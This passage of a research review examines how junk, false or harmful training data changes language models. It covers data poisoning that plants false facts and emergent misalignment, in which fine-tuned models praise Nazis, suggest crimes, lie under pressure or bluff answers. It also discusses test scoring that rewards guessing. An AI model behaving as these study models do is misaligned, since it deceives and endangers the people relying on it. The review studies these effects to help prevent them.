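| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −6.7 | −20.2 | +16.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.9 | −0.8 | +7.4 | +2.8 |

These results all show harm, but Llama is the most sensitive model overall, and most of the striking figures come from it. Shallow junk had weaker and less consistent effects, and Qwen 3 4B was 7.6 points safer on AdvBench after training on shallow junk than after training on its control.

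To summarise across models, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

$$g = c \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{junk}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $c$ is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. They report effects larger than 0.3 on reasoning, long texts, safety and undesirable personality traits. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Four models that differ widely to begin with are too few to estimate $g$ precisely, so the consistent direction of the effects in the table is probably better evidence than their size.

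### The personality scores

Training on popular junk raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7 on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. Training on the control posts raised it to 39.7, about half as large an increase. Popular junk also led to higher scores than the control for narcissism (47.0 versus 21.9) and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people (33.0 versus 23.7), and a lower score for agreeableness (64.3 versus 75.3).

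Other scores changed in ways the researchers considered improvements. Extraversion rose from 44.3 to 54.1 with popular junk. With shallow junk, agreeableness rose from 70.6 to 82.0 and openness from 56.5 to 73.2, while narcissism, Machiavellianism and neuroticism fell slightly. However, psychopathy rose with shallow junk too, from 25.8 to 46.1.

The model may have picked up the tone of the posts, since popular junk was angrier, more negative and more insulting than its control. But toxicity alone doesn't explain why popular junk had a stronger effect on personality than shallow junk, because the difference in toxicity between junk and control was larger for shallow junk. Xing and colleagues treat these properties of the text only as possible causes.

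It's also unclear what a personality test measures in a language model. People answer such tests by describing themselves, and a model can produce a self-description that has nothing to do with its behaviour. TRAIT tries to avoid this by describing a concrete situation and asking what to do, with many differently worded situations for each trait. That is better evidence, but the model still only picks an option from a list. If the options for and against a trait are balanced, a model that has become worse at telling them apart will drift from an extreme score towards the middle. This could explain part of the rise from 2.2, but not a score of 75.7, which is well above the middle.

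The scores are also unstable. Llama's psychopathy score was 9.3 after training on a mixture with 80% shallow junk, far below its scores with both pure junk and pure control data. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 0.3 to 1.1 with popular junk. TRAIT does show that Llama's choices changed a great deal, but not whether the model would also treat users more callously in conversation. Training on wrong advice can change a model's character as well, and researchers have studied that effect with open-ended questions.

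### Skipped reasoning and attempts at repair

The most common fault in Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge was what the researchers call thought-skipping. The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, but the model answers immediately, or makes a plan and leaves out some of its steps. When the model was trained on popular junk, 75% of its wrong answers contained no reasoning, compared with 30% when it was trained on posts selected only for shortness, so the brevity of the training text does not fully explain the fault.

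Skipping the reasoning doesn't explain every mistake, though. The popular-junk model gave 99 more wrong answers than the short-post model (501 against 402), but about 255 more wrong answers without reasoning. Both models must have answered many of the same questions wrong, with only the popular-junk model leaving out the reasoning.

A model that skips reasoning steps may have lost the ability to reason or only the habit of reasoning step by step. Xing and colleagues tested this by having the damaged model criticise its own answers and revise them. It skipped fewer steps but made even more errors, which suggests that it had lost more than the habit. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, the damaged model skipped steps about as often as the starting model after six rounds, and it corrected many of its answers. But the stronger model also supplied facts and logic, so this doesn't show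 what the damaged model could have done on its own.

They then tried to repair the damage with more training. They tried next-token training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, twice the amount of junk, and training on the control posts. More instruction tuning worked best, using all 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 5,000, or nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. Even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the starting model on ARC-Challenge and 9 points below it on RULER, and their risk score on AdvBench was 17.4 points higher. The extra training recovered about 3 of the 20 points lost in reasoning, 14 of 23 on long texts and 10 of 27 in safety.

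The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. That may be too strong, because the attempted repair was modest by a developer's standards. It included no preference training or reinforcement learning, and Alpaca is a general instruction set that can itself weaken refusals, so it is poorly suited to restoring them. The experiment does show that a small amount of ordinary clean text doesn't cancel out an equal amount of junk, and that safety and reasoning recover at different rates.

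The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At ten times the standard rate, even the control posts cut the RULER score to 40.3, and junk cut it to 11.6. At a tenth of the standard rate, the scores were 91.9 with control posts and 87.6 with junk. Most of the damage at the standard rate appeared after a single pass over the posts, so repetition is not the main cause.

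### Posts written by AI agents

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with posts from Moltbook, a social media site modelled on Reddit. AI agents, which are language models set up to act on their own, write nearly all of its posts. The researchers collected about 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct on them at three strengths. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts.

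They tested truthfulness with a version of TruthfulQA in which the model must pick the one true answer. They also asked the models open-ended questions designed to reveal bad intentions. Another language model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 99.4 ± 1.2 |
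| Moltbook, low strength | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 96.9 ± 2.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 88.8 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 94.4 ± 4.3 |
| Reddit, low | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 | 98.8 ± 1.6 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 | 89.4 ± 21.5 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 90.0 ± 11.4 |

Truthfulness fell sharply, and by about the same amount for both kinds of post. Without the Reddit control, the drop from 36.6 to 18.7 would have looked like a danger specific to text written by AI agents. Both sets of models scored near chance after training, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between them.

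The alignment results are weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They describe a consistent decline to between 70 and 80, but only the models trained at medium strength scored that low, with very wide margins of error. The strongest Moltbook training barely changed the score. Coherence also fell the most, or nearly the most, at medium strength, so some of the low alignment scores may reflect incoherent answers rather than misalignment.

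The study includes no standard benchmark of knowledge or reasoning. Its closest measure of capability is coherence, so the results don't show whether the model became less truthful because it knew less or because it repeated popular errors. The comparison matches the number of posts but not the number of tokens. It also has no control run on clean text, such as the C4 run in the brain rot experiment. It can therefore not separate the effect of social media from that of fine-tuning in general, though it does separate the effect of AI authorship from that of social media.

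Two-thirds of the Moltbook posts were neutral in tone, and anger was the main emotion in only 63. Truthfulness still fell, so hostile language can't be the main reason for the drop.

### Larger models

Xing and colleagues repeated one part of their experiment with Llama 3 70B. After training on popular junk, it lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, only slightly less than the 8B model's 5.9. On the easier ARC questions, it lost 2.3 points, much less than the 8B model's 7.5. The researchers ran no control at this size, so further training of any kind could account for some of the loss. They report no safety or personality scores for the 70B model.

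Safety may well depend on size in a different way. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), every kind of fine-tuning tested made Llama 3.1 8B more harmful, while some kinds made the 70B version slightly less harmful. On average, the fine-tuned small models gave critically harmful answers 41% of the time and the larger ones 26%. If the same holds for continual pretraining on tweets, the large safety losses in the 8B model would overstate the risk to larger assistants. This is still a guess, because no independent group appears to have repeated the brain rot experiment on a larger model with matched controls and safety tests.

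## False statements in the training data: truthfulness can fall while benchmarks hold

A falsehood changes what follows a given text (conditional shift), and the training loss shows why a model learns it. Suppose a question appears many times in the training data, and a share $q_y$ of the texts give the answer $y$. The model's average loss on the answer is

$$-\sum_y q_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The loss is lowest when $p_y = q_y$ for every answer, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the texts repeat a myth and 30% correct it, the ideal base model gives the myth a probability of 70%. Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true.

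Truth might still have an advantage if true statements fit together better than false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with small models trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect answers. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes showed no preference for the truth. They preferred the correct answer in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, or 46.7% to 49.3% when both answers had the same length. Varied errors, by contrast, split the probability among many wrong answers.

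A model that has learned a myth and repeats it is untruthful but not dishonest, since it states what it represents as true. But *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of medical questions, found that models also wrote misinformation on request when they had the knowledge to recognise it as false. Removing false pages from the training data would do little to prevent this. Most of the experiments below measure only truthfulness.

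### Training on 52 false facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how easily false text replaces facts a model has already learned. They paired well-known facts with plausible wrong answers, such as Marseille for the capital of France and tiger for the fastest animal, and wrote each version in many forms, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then continued the pretraining of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only text about 52 of these facts. The share of the text giving the wrong answer was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

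At a dose of 10%, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% at a dose of 50% and to more than 55% at doses of 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's summary gives the 55% figure for all doses from 50% up, but its detailed results support it only for 90% and 100%.) Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% at every dose, so the false text replaced correct answers with the specific false ones and did not make the models less decisive in general.

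Even when true and false versions were equally common in the new text, the models chose the false answer less than a third of the time, presumably because the original pretraining had favoured the true one. In the small web search by Mohri and colleagues, the worst subject was medical genetics, where about 8% of the relevant pages were contradicting pages, close to the lowest dose here. The higher doses are more relevant to subjects on which nearly everything written is wrong, or to updates from a single bad source.

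The change was often sudden. Churina and colleagues tracked the difference

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question})$$

which is positive when the model favours the truth. It tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then drop quickly below zero. With entirely false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who tested the model only at the start of an update could miss it.

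### Whether the model still knows the truth

Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token, to find where in the network the change occurred. At doses of 50% and above, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36 of their 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model. On the question about the fastest animal, the internal state favoured "cheetah" for about the first 26 layers and then shifted sharply to "tiger".

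That pattern isn't general. Averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers show almost no preference between the true and false answers, even early in training. The late layers may be where any answer, true or false, first becomes readable with this method. If the pattern were general, it would matter for honesty, because a model that works out the right answer and then outputs the wrong one is closer to lying than a model that has lost the fact.

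The researchers also copied the internal state of a clean model into the altered one at a single layer. This restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked less well where the false preference was stronger. The recovery doesn't show that the altered model still holds the fact, because the copied state comes from a model that does.

Early in training, models asked to explain their false answers gave fluent justifications, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. This is weak evidence of a changed belief, since the prompt already contained the false answer and asked only for reasons. Later in training, the false answers remained, but the explanations degenerated into repeated phrases and holiday chatter. The models were losing their ability to follow instructions as well as their knowledge of facts.

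### What happened on the other tests

Churina and colleagues also ran four tests unrelated to the 52 facts. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday situation. BBEH Logic tests formal reasoning. The other two, TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF, test alignment. The scores are percentages averaged over several points in training.

| Model and test | Start | 10% false | 50% false | 90% false | 100% false |
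|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, HellaSwag | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| 3B, BBEH Logic | 86.0 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| 3B, TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 23.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| 3B, HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| 7B, HellaSwag | 57.9 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 36.5 |
| 7B, BBEH Logic | 47.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| 7B, HH-RLHF | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |

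Commonsense reasoning scores fell by 12 to 27 points while the alignment scores barely changed. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that bad data always damages alignment first.

However, neither half of the comparison is reliable. The alignment scores had almost no room to fall, because the TruthfulQA scores started near the level of guessing, and 49% on HH-RLHF is also about what guessing would give if the test asks a model to pick the better of two answers, as the scores suggest. TruthfulQA also doesn't cover these 52 facts, so a model could confidently say that Marseille is the capital of France and keep its score.

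The fall in commonsense reasoning probably has little to do with falsehood. It was about as large with 10% false text as with 100%. Churina and colleagues also trained a 3B model on true versions only, and it lost 15 to 17 points on HellaSwag by the later stages. The lowest score in the 3B runs with false text was 17.6 points below the start. The researchers call the loss in the control run modest and attribute the rest to the false text, but the 3B model lost almost as much without false text. Training on thousands of variations of the same 52 facts seems to be enough to cause the fall. The 7B model lost more, but it had no control run with only true text.

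The 7B model's large gain in logic is also hard to interpret. The model started almost 40 points behind the smaller one, which suggests that something other than reasoning, such as the format of its answers, lowered its starting score.

So the experiment demonstrates that false text can replace specific facts, but says little about which of the broader abilities or behaviours suffers first.

### A very small dose of medical misinformation

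In a study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, false medical text made up a far smaller share of the training data: 0.001%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Layer of Truth*, where a dose of 10% changed few answers, because the two percentages have different bases. Churina and colleagues measured false text as a share of the text about the facts in question, while Alber and colleagues measured it as a share of all training text. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, which could be a substantial part of the dataset's text on one narrow medical subject.

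The harm here comes from wrong answers, not from more malicious ones, so this is also a loss of truthfulness. It is a loss of capability too, since the model answers medical questions less accurately than before. A benchmark with enough questions on the affected subjects should in principle have detected it. Scores on the general benchmarks held because their questions cover many subjects, so a few changed answers barely affect the average.

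A second review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the main evidence of safety, and recommends checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases. Alber and colleagues built such a check, and it detected harm that tests of the model's general ability had missed. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

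### Why a model trained only on true statements still makes things up

Language models would still give many false answers even if every false statement were filtered out of their training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a base model trained on error-free text will still produce some hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Their main example is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from other facts of the same kind.

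Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about people who appear more than once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the remaining 999 is about the same person. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same source would be about people who don't appear in the data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

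If users ask about people in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions will concern someone the model has never seen. A base model imitates its training text, where a sentence about a birthday nearly always gives a date, so it will guess a date for these people too. The guess will be right about once in 365 times, so the model's error rate on birthdays will be just under 20%, roughly the share of statements that are about people who appear only once.

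The rate is a proportion of statements, not of people. If the data covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the rate would be about 5%.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of statements about people who appear only once, $N$ is the number of statements, and $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training source. With only 1,000 statements, the third term is about 2.4, so the formula gives no useful minimum error rate and the example above is only an illustration. With 100 million statements and the same 20% share, the minimum is about 18%, minus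 $\delta$.

The proof uses a text generator as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and false otherwise. No classifier can tell the true birthday from the false ones for a person who isn't in the data. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated generator's error rate must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate. Minimising prediction loss pushes the calibration error $\delta$ towards zero, so ordinary pretraining leads to these errors.

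Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that fits this account in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them throughout training. For a long time the models learned only general patterns, such as which cities are common birthplaces. When they began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to hallucinate, making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen, even though the data contained no false statements. Later fine-tuning on true facts about new people quickly damaged what the models knew about the original ones.

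More data would reduce the share of people the model has never seen, but it might not end the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that produces statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce false ones, however much data it has. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

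### Repeating facts, and what deduplication does

If facts that appear only once lead to hallucination, repeating some of them might reduce it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this by fine-tuning four older models on 10,000 invented biographies. They varied the share of biographies that appeared only once, and the models hallucinated less when that share was lower. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as before the repetition, although normal training would have continued to improve it slowly.

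The 40% is a best case, and it comes from T5-Small, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. The researchers also tested two GPT-2 models, whose decoder-only design is much closer to that of today's assistants. In those models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased it. Repeating biographies at both stages made little difference in any of the models.

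Repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so when it writes freely it produces them more often and guesses less often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model writing about fewer people, not from its having learned more. Miao and Kearns warn that a model could become fixated on the repeated examples.

They argue that their results challenge the practice of removing all duplicates. In the birthday example, suppose the 800 remaining statements concern 160 people who appear five times each. If deduplication left one statement per person, there would be 360 statements, and the share about people who appear once would rise from 20% to 100%. But deduplication removes copies of pages, so a birthday that appears on five differently worded pages would still appear five times.

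The flattened data would also no longer be a fair sample of the original source, so the 100% figure wouldn't estimate how many of the users' questions concern unknown people. Ardalani and colleagues found that deduplication saves a great deal of computation. A sensible compromise would be to remove copied pages and then deliberately repeat facts from reliable sources, ideally in new wording. Neither Miao and Kearns nor Zucchet and colleagues tested this when pretraining a large model.

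Repetition may also reduce capability. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. They measured discovery by counting how often the models proposed the exact formula of a material added to a public database after the training data's cutoff date.

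The models made more discoveries when more combinations appeared only once in the training data. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, the same change made both correct new formulas and hallucinated ones more common. A model has to go beyond its training data to produce either kind.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on the data three or five times in the second stage, the link between combinations appearing only once and discoveries disappeared. The extra passes helped when few combinations appeared only once, but a single pass worked best when many did. They repeated the whole dataset, not a selected 5%, so the result doesn't directly contradict Miao and Kearns. But it suggests that developers who repeat data to suppress hallucination should also check whether the model has become less inventive.

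### Errors that only the expression of doubt can remove

Better data can remove errors that came from the data. If a false answer dominates the texts on some subject, a developer can delete the texts that give it or add correct ones until the true answer is more common. Post-training can also help with popular misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues note, and developers have the advantage of knowing many of them. Covering more obscure facts, and covering them more often, can reduce errors about those facts. But some questions will always concern facts that are missing from the data or appear too rarely for the model to learn. The model can answer those truthfully only by admitting that it doesn't know or by looking the answer up.

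Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of "true" answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. But it counts every output other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, and point out that a program with a table of known answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be very limited, but it shows that hallucination is inevitable only for a model that has to answer every question.

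Assistants often guess because their tests reward it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests will train it to guess rather than admit it doesn't know.

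They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. The random guess at a birthday would lose almost 9 points on average. They suggest adding this rule to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the others still reward guessing.

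Bluffing is also a failure of honesty, unlike repeating a learned myth. A model that assigns "March 7" a probability of 1/365 but still presents it as someone's birthday is asserting something it doesn't represent as true. A model can bluff even if every page in its training data is accurate.

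## Wrong or harmful examples: how a small share can change a model's character

Text that calls Marseille the capital of France makes a model wrong about that fact, but some bad examples change how a model behaves on subjects they never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

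Two control datasets help to explain the result. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. The second kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and models trained on it also behaved normally on the standard test questions. On those questions, the insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it implied that the assistant was working against the user. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions were worded like the teaching requests.

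Nearly all the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, which differs from pretraining in ways that probably matter. In fine-tuning, every example is an answer from the assistant, and the examples come at the end of training. In pretraining, bad answers come from many different writers, make up a small part of trillions of tokens, and are followed by all of post-training. The experiments therefore show that bad answers among an assistant's own training examples can cause emergent misalignment, but not that the same share of bad answers on the web would have the same effect. Some of the experiments do indicate what pretraining contributes.

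### A character the model already knew

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding from code to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

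Training on wrong answers made the model misaligned, whatever the subject, and training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. So weakened refusals, which fine-tuning on harmless text can also cause, can't explain the misalignment.

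To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many components, each active on only a small share of text. Theirs had 2.1 million components. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested each one by adding it to the model's internal state directly:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

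Here $h$ is the internal state at a middle layer, $d$ is the component's direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move $h$ along $d$. For ten components, a positive $\alpha$ made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative $\alpha$ reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The component with the strongest effect responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of bad advice given as a joke.

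They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely. Strengthening a malicious character would make all 6,000 bad answers more likely at once, and it would also strengthen the character's other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how the share of bad examples could matter. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of two characters, one careful and one malicious, and training updates the odds between them by Bayes' rule. Each bad example is $a$ times as likely to come from the malicious character, and each good example is $b$ times as likely to come from the careful one. The malicious character then gains ground when the share $p$ of bad examples satisfies

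$$p > \frac{\ln b}{\ln a + \ln b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 10, the threshold is 50%. But a malicious adviser would also give many correct answers, so $b$ is probably much smaller, and at $b = 1.5$ the threshold falls to 15%. The threshold rises when the bad examples are weaker evidence of malice. Well-meaning programmers often write insecure code, so $a$ might be only 2 for code, which would put the threshold at 37% if $b$ is still 1.5. These numbers are invented, and real training resembles Bayes' rule only loosely, but the calculation suggests that there is no reason to expect the same threshold for every subject.

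### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Two later studies used similar mixtures. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures for code, finance, health and law. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical answers to about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and used them to train two smaller open models. The smallest share of wrong answers reported to have an effect differs widely between the studies.

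| Study | Bad examples | Lowest dose with an effect | Number of bad examples | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% | 4,500 | Misaligned answers |
| | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | 1,500 | Misaligned answers |
| | Either of these | 5% | 300 | Activity of the toxic persona |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial, health or legal advice | 10% or above 75%, depending on the passage | 600 or above 4,500 | Misaligned answers |
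| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | 1% | About 100 | Honesty under pressure |

When 5% of the training data was bad, the model's toxic persona component was clearly more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers. Monitoring this component could therefore give developers an early warning. It is less clear whether a model in this state is dangerous, since the only sign of trouble is internal.

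The results of Ouyang and colleagues are hard to use because parts of their paper contradict one another. In the conclusion, they report a dramatic drop in both performance and safety with just 10% wrong data. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% wrong data harms performance but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect on both insignificant and describe a noticeable change in alignment only above 75% wrong data, with no change for code. They do consistently report that models need at least 50% correct data to perform reliably.

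The design has weaknesses too. The baseline with no wrong data is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wrong answers from that of fine-tuning itself. The researchers also tested the models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token at every step. This would miss bad answers that a model gives only sometimes, and could be one reason their threshold for health advice looks so much higher than the one Wang and colleagues found.

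Hu and colleagues measured something subtler than open malice. Their main test, MASK, first establishes what a model represents as true by asking a plain question. It then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, such as selling a product that it has information against. If $M(x)$ is the answer to the plain question and $M(x^{\text{press}})$ the answer under pressure, the model counts as dishonest when

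$$M(x^{\text{press}}) \neq M(x)$$

When 1% of the training data consisted of bad medical answers, scores on a test of honesty, rather than truthfulness, fell 25% from their starting value in Qwen 2.5 7B and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's score was more than 30% lower than that of a copy fine-tuned only on the ordinary examples.

A second test, DeceptionBench, gave weaker results. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% in the control model to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. Judging by the published percentages, the test has only about 180 questions, so the rise at 2% amounts to about seven answers. Llama showed no steady trend, with a rate of 25.7% in the control model, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The 1% figure justifies checking small models for dishonesty after fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence for a general threshold.

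Percentages can also mislead because the number of bad examples matters, not only their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had at least as large an effect. Training on a random 1%, or 59 examples, did not cause much misalignment.

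The examples also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it makes to the model's parameters with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, presumably because the remaining examples were more harmful on average. The most influential examples differed between models, so a developer can't rely on one list of the worst examples for every model.

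### Skill in the trained subject and general skill

General capability did not fall in the honesty experiment. Hu and colleagues used MMLU and benchmarks of school mathematics, programming and graduate-level science to test models trained with 5%, 10% and 20% bad data. Qwen scored 69.74 on MMLU when trained with 5% bad data, and the control model trained without bad data scored 64.48.

That rise probably doesn't mean that wrong medical answers made Qwen more knowledgeable. Its score was about 67.5 at both higher doses, and Llama's stayed between 69.5 and 70.2 throughout. Both models' mathematics scores also barely changed. The safest reading is that the scores didn't decline. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have seen no sign that the model had become less honest.

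Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy and safety both fell when most of the data were wrong, but their 100 test questions per subject came from the same subject as the wrong training answers. A model trained to answer health questions wrongly will do worse on health questions, whatever happens to its mathematics. Hu and colleagues measured general skill with MMLU, where a few worse medical answers would hardly change the score, and did not test medical skill separately. The two studies are therefore compatible, because bad examples can damage skill in their own subject and change the model's character while leaving its general skill intact.

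Even in the subject of the bad examples, a model's worse answers may not mean that it has lost capability. A model that has learned to give bad advice could still be able to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar number of correct health answers worked almost as well. This quick recovery suggests that the bad examples had changed the model's habits more than its knowledge, although the researchers measured misalignment, not accuracy.

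### Why random errors probably do less

In the two-character calculation, a bad example matters only if the malicious character is more likely to have produced it. A garbled sentence or a random wrong number is about equally unlikely to come from either character, so $a$ is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Bad advice that is competent and looks deliberate is much more likely to come from the malicious character, so it shifts the odds strongly toward that character.

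Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built this idea into a system that predicts misalignment before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on various sets of examples, 32 in all, and used multiple-choice questions to test for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and power-seeking. A language model then read each dataset and rated it from 0 to 100 on four "drivers" of broad misalignment:

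- Persona is whether the examples teach a consistent bad character or contain isolated errors.
- Coherence is whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional or looks like noise.
- Breadth is whether it reflects a general attitude, such as disregard for the truth, or a slip on one topic.
- Dose is how common and how strong the bad examples are.

The drivers summarise earlier research and are part of the rating model's instructions. Chen and colleagues did not measure each driver's effect separately, and their forecasts use only the coherence rating. They compared each dataset's highest coherence rating for any kind of misbehaviour with the number of kinds that increased after fine-tuning, and found a correlation of 0.79.

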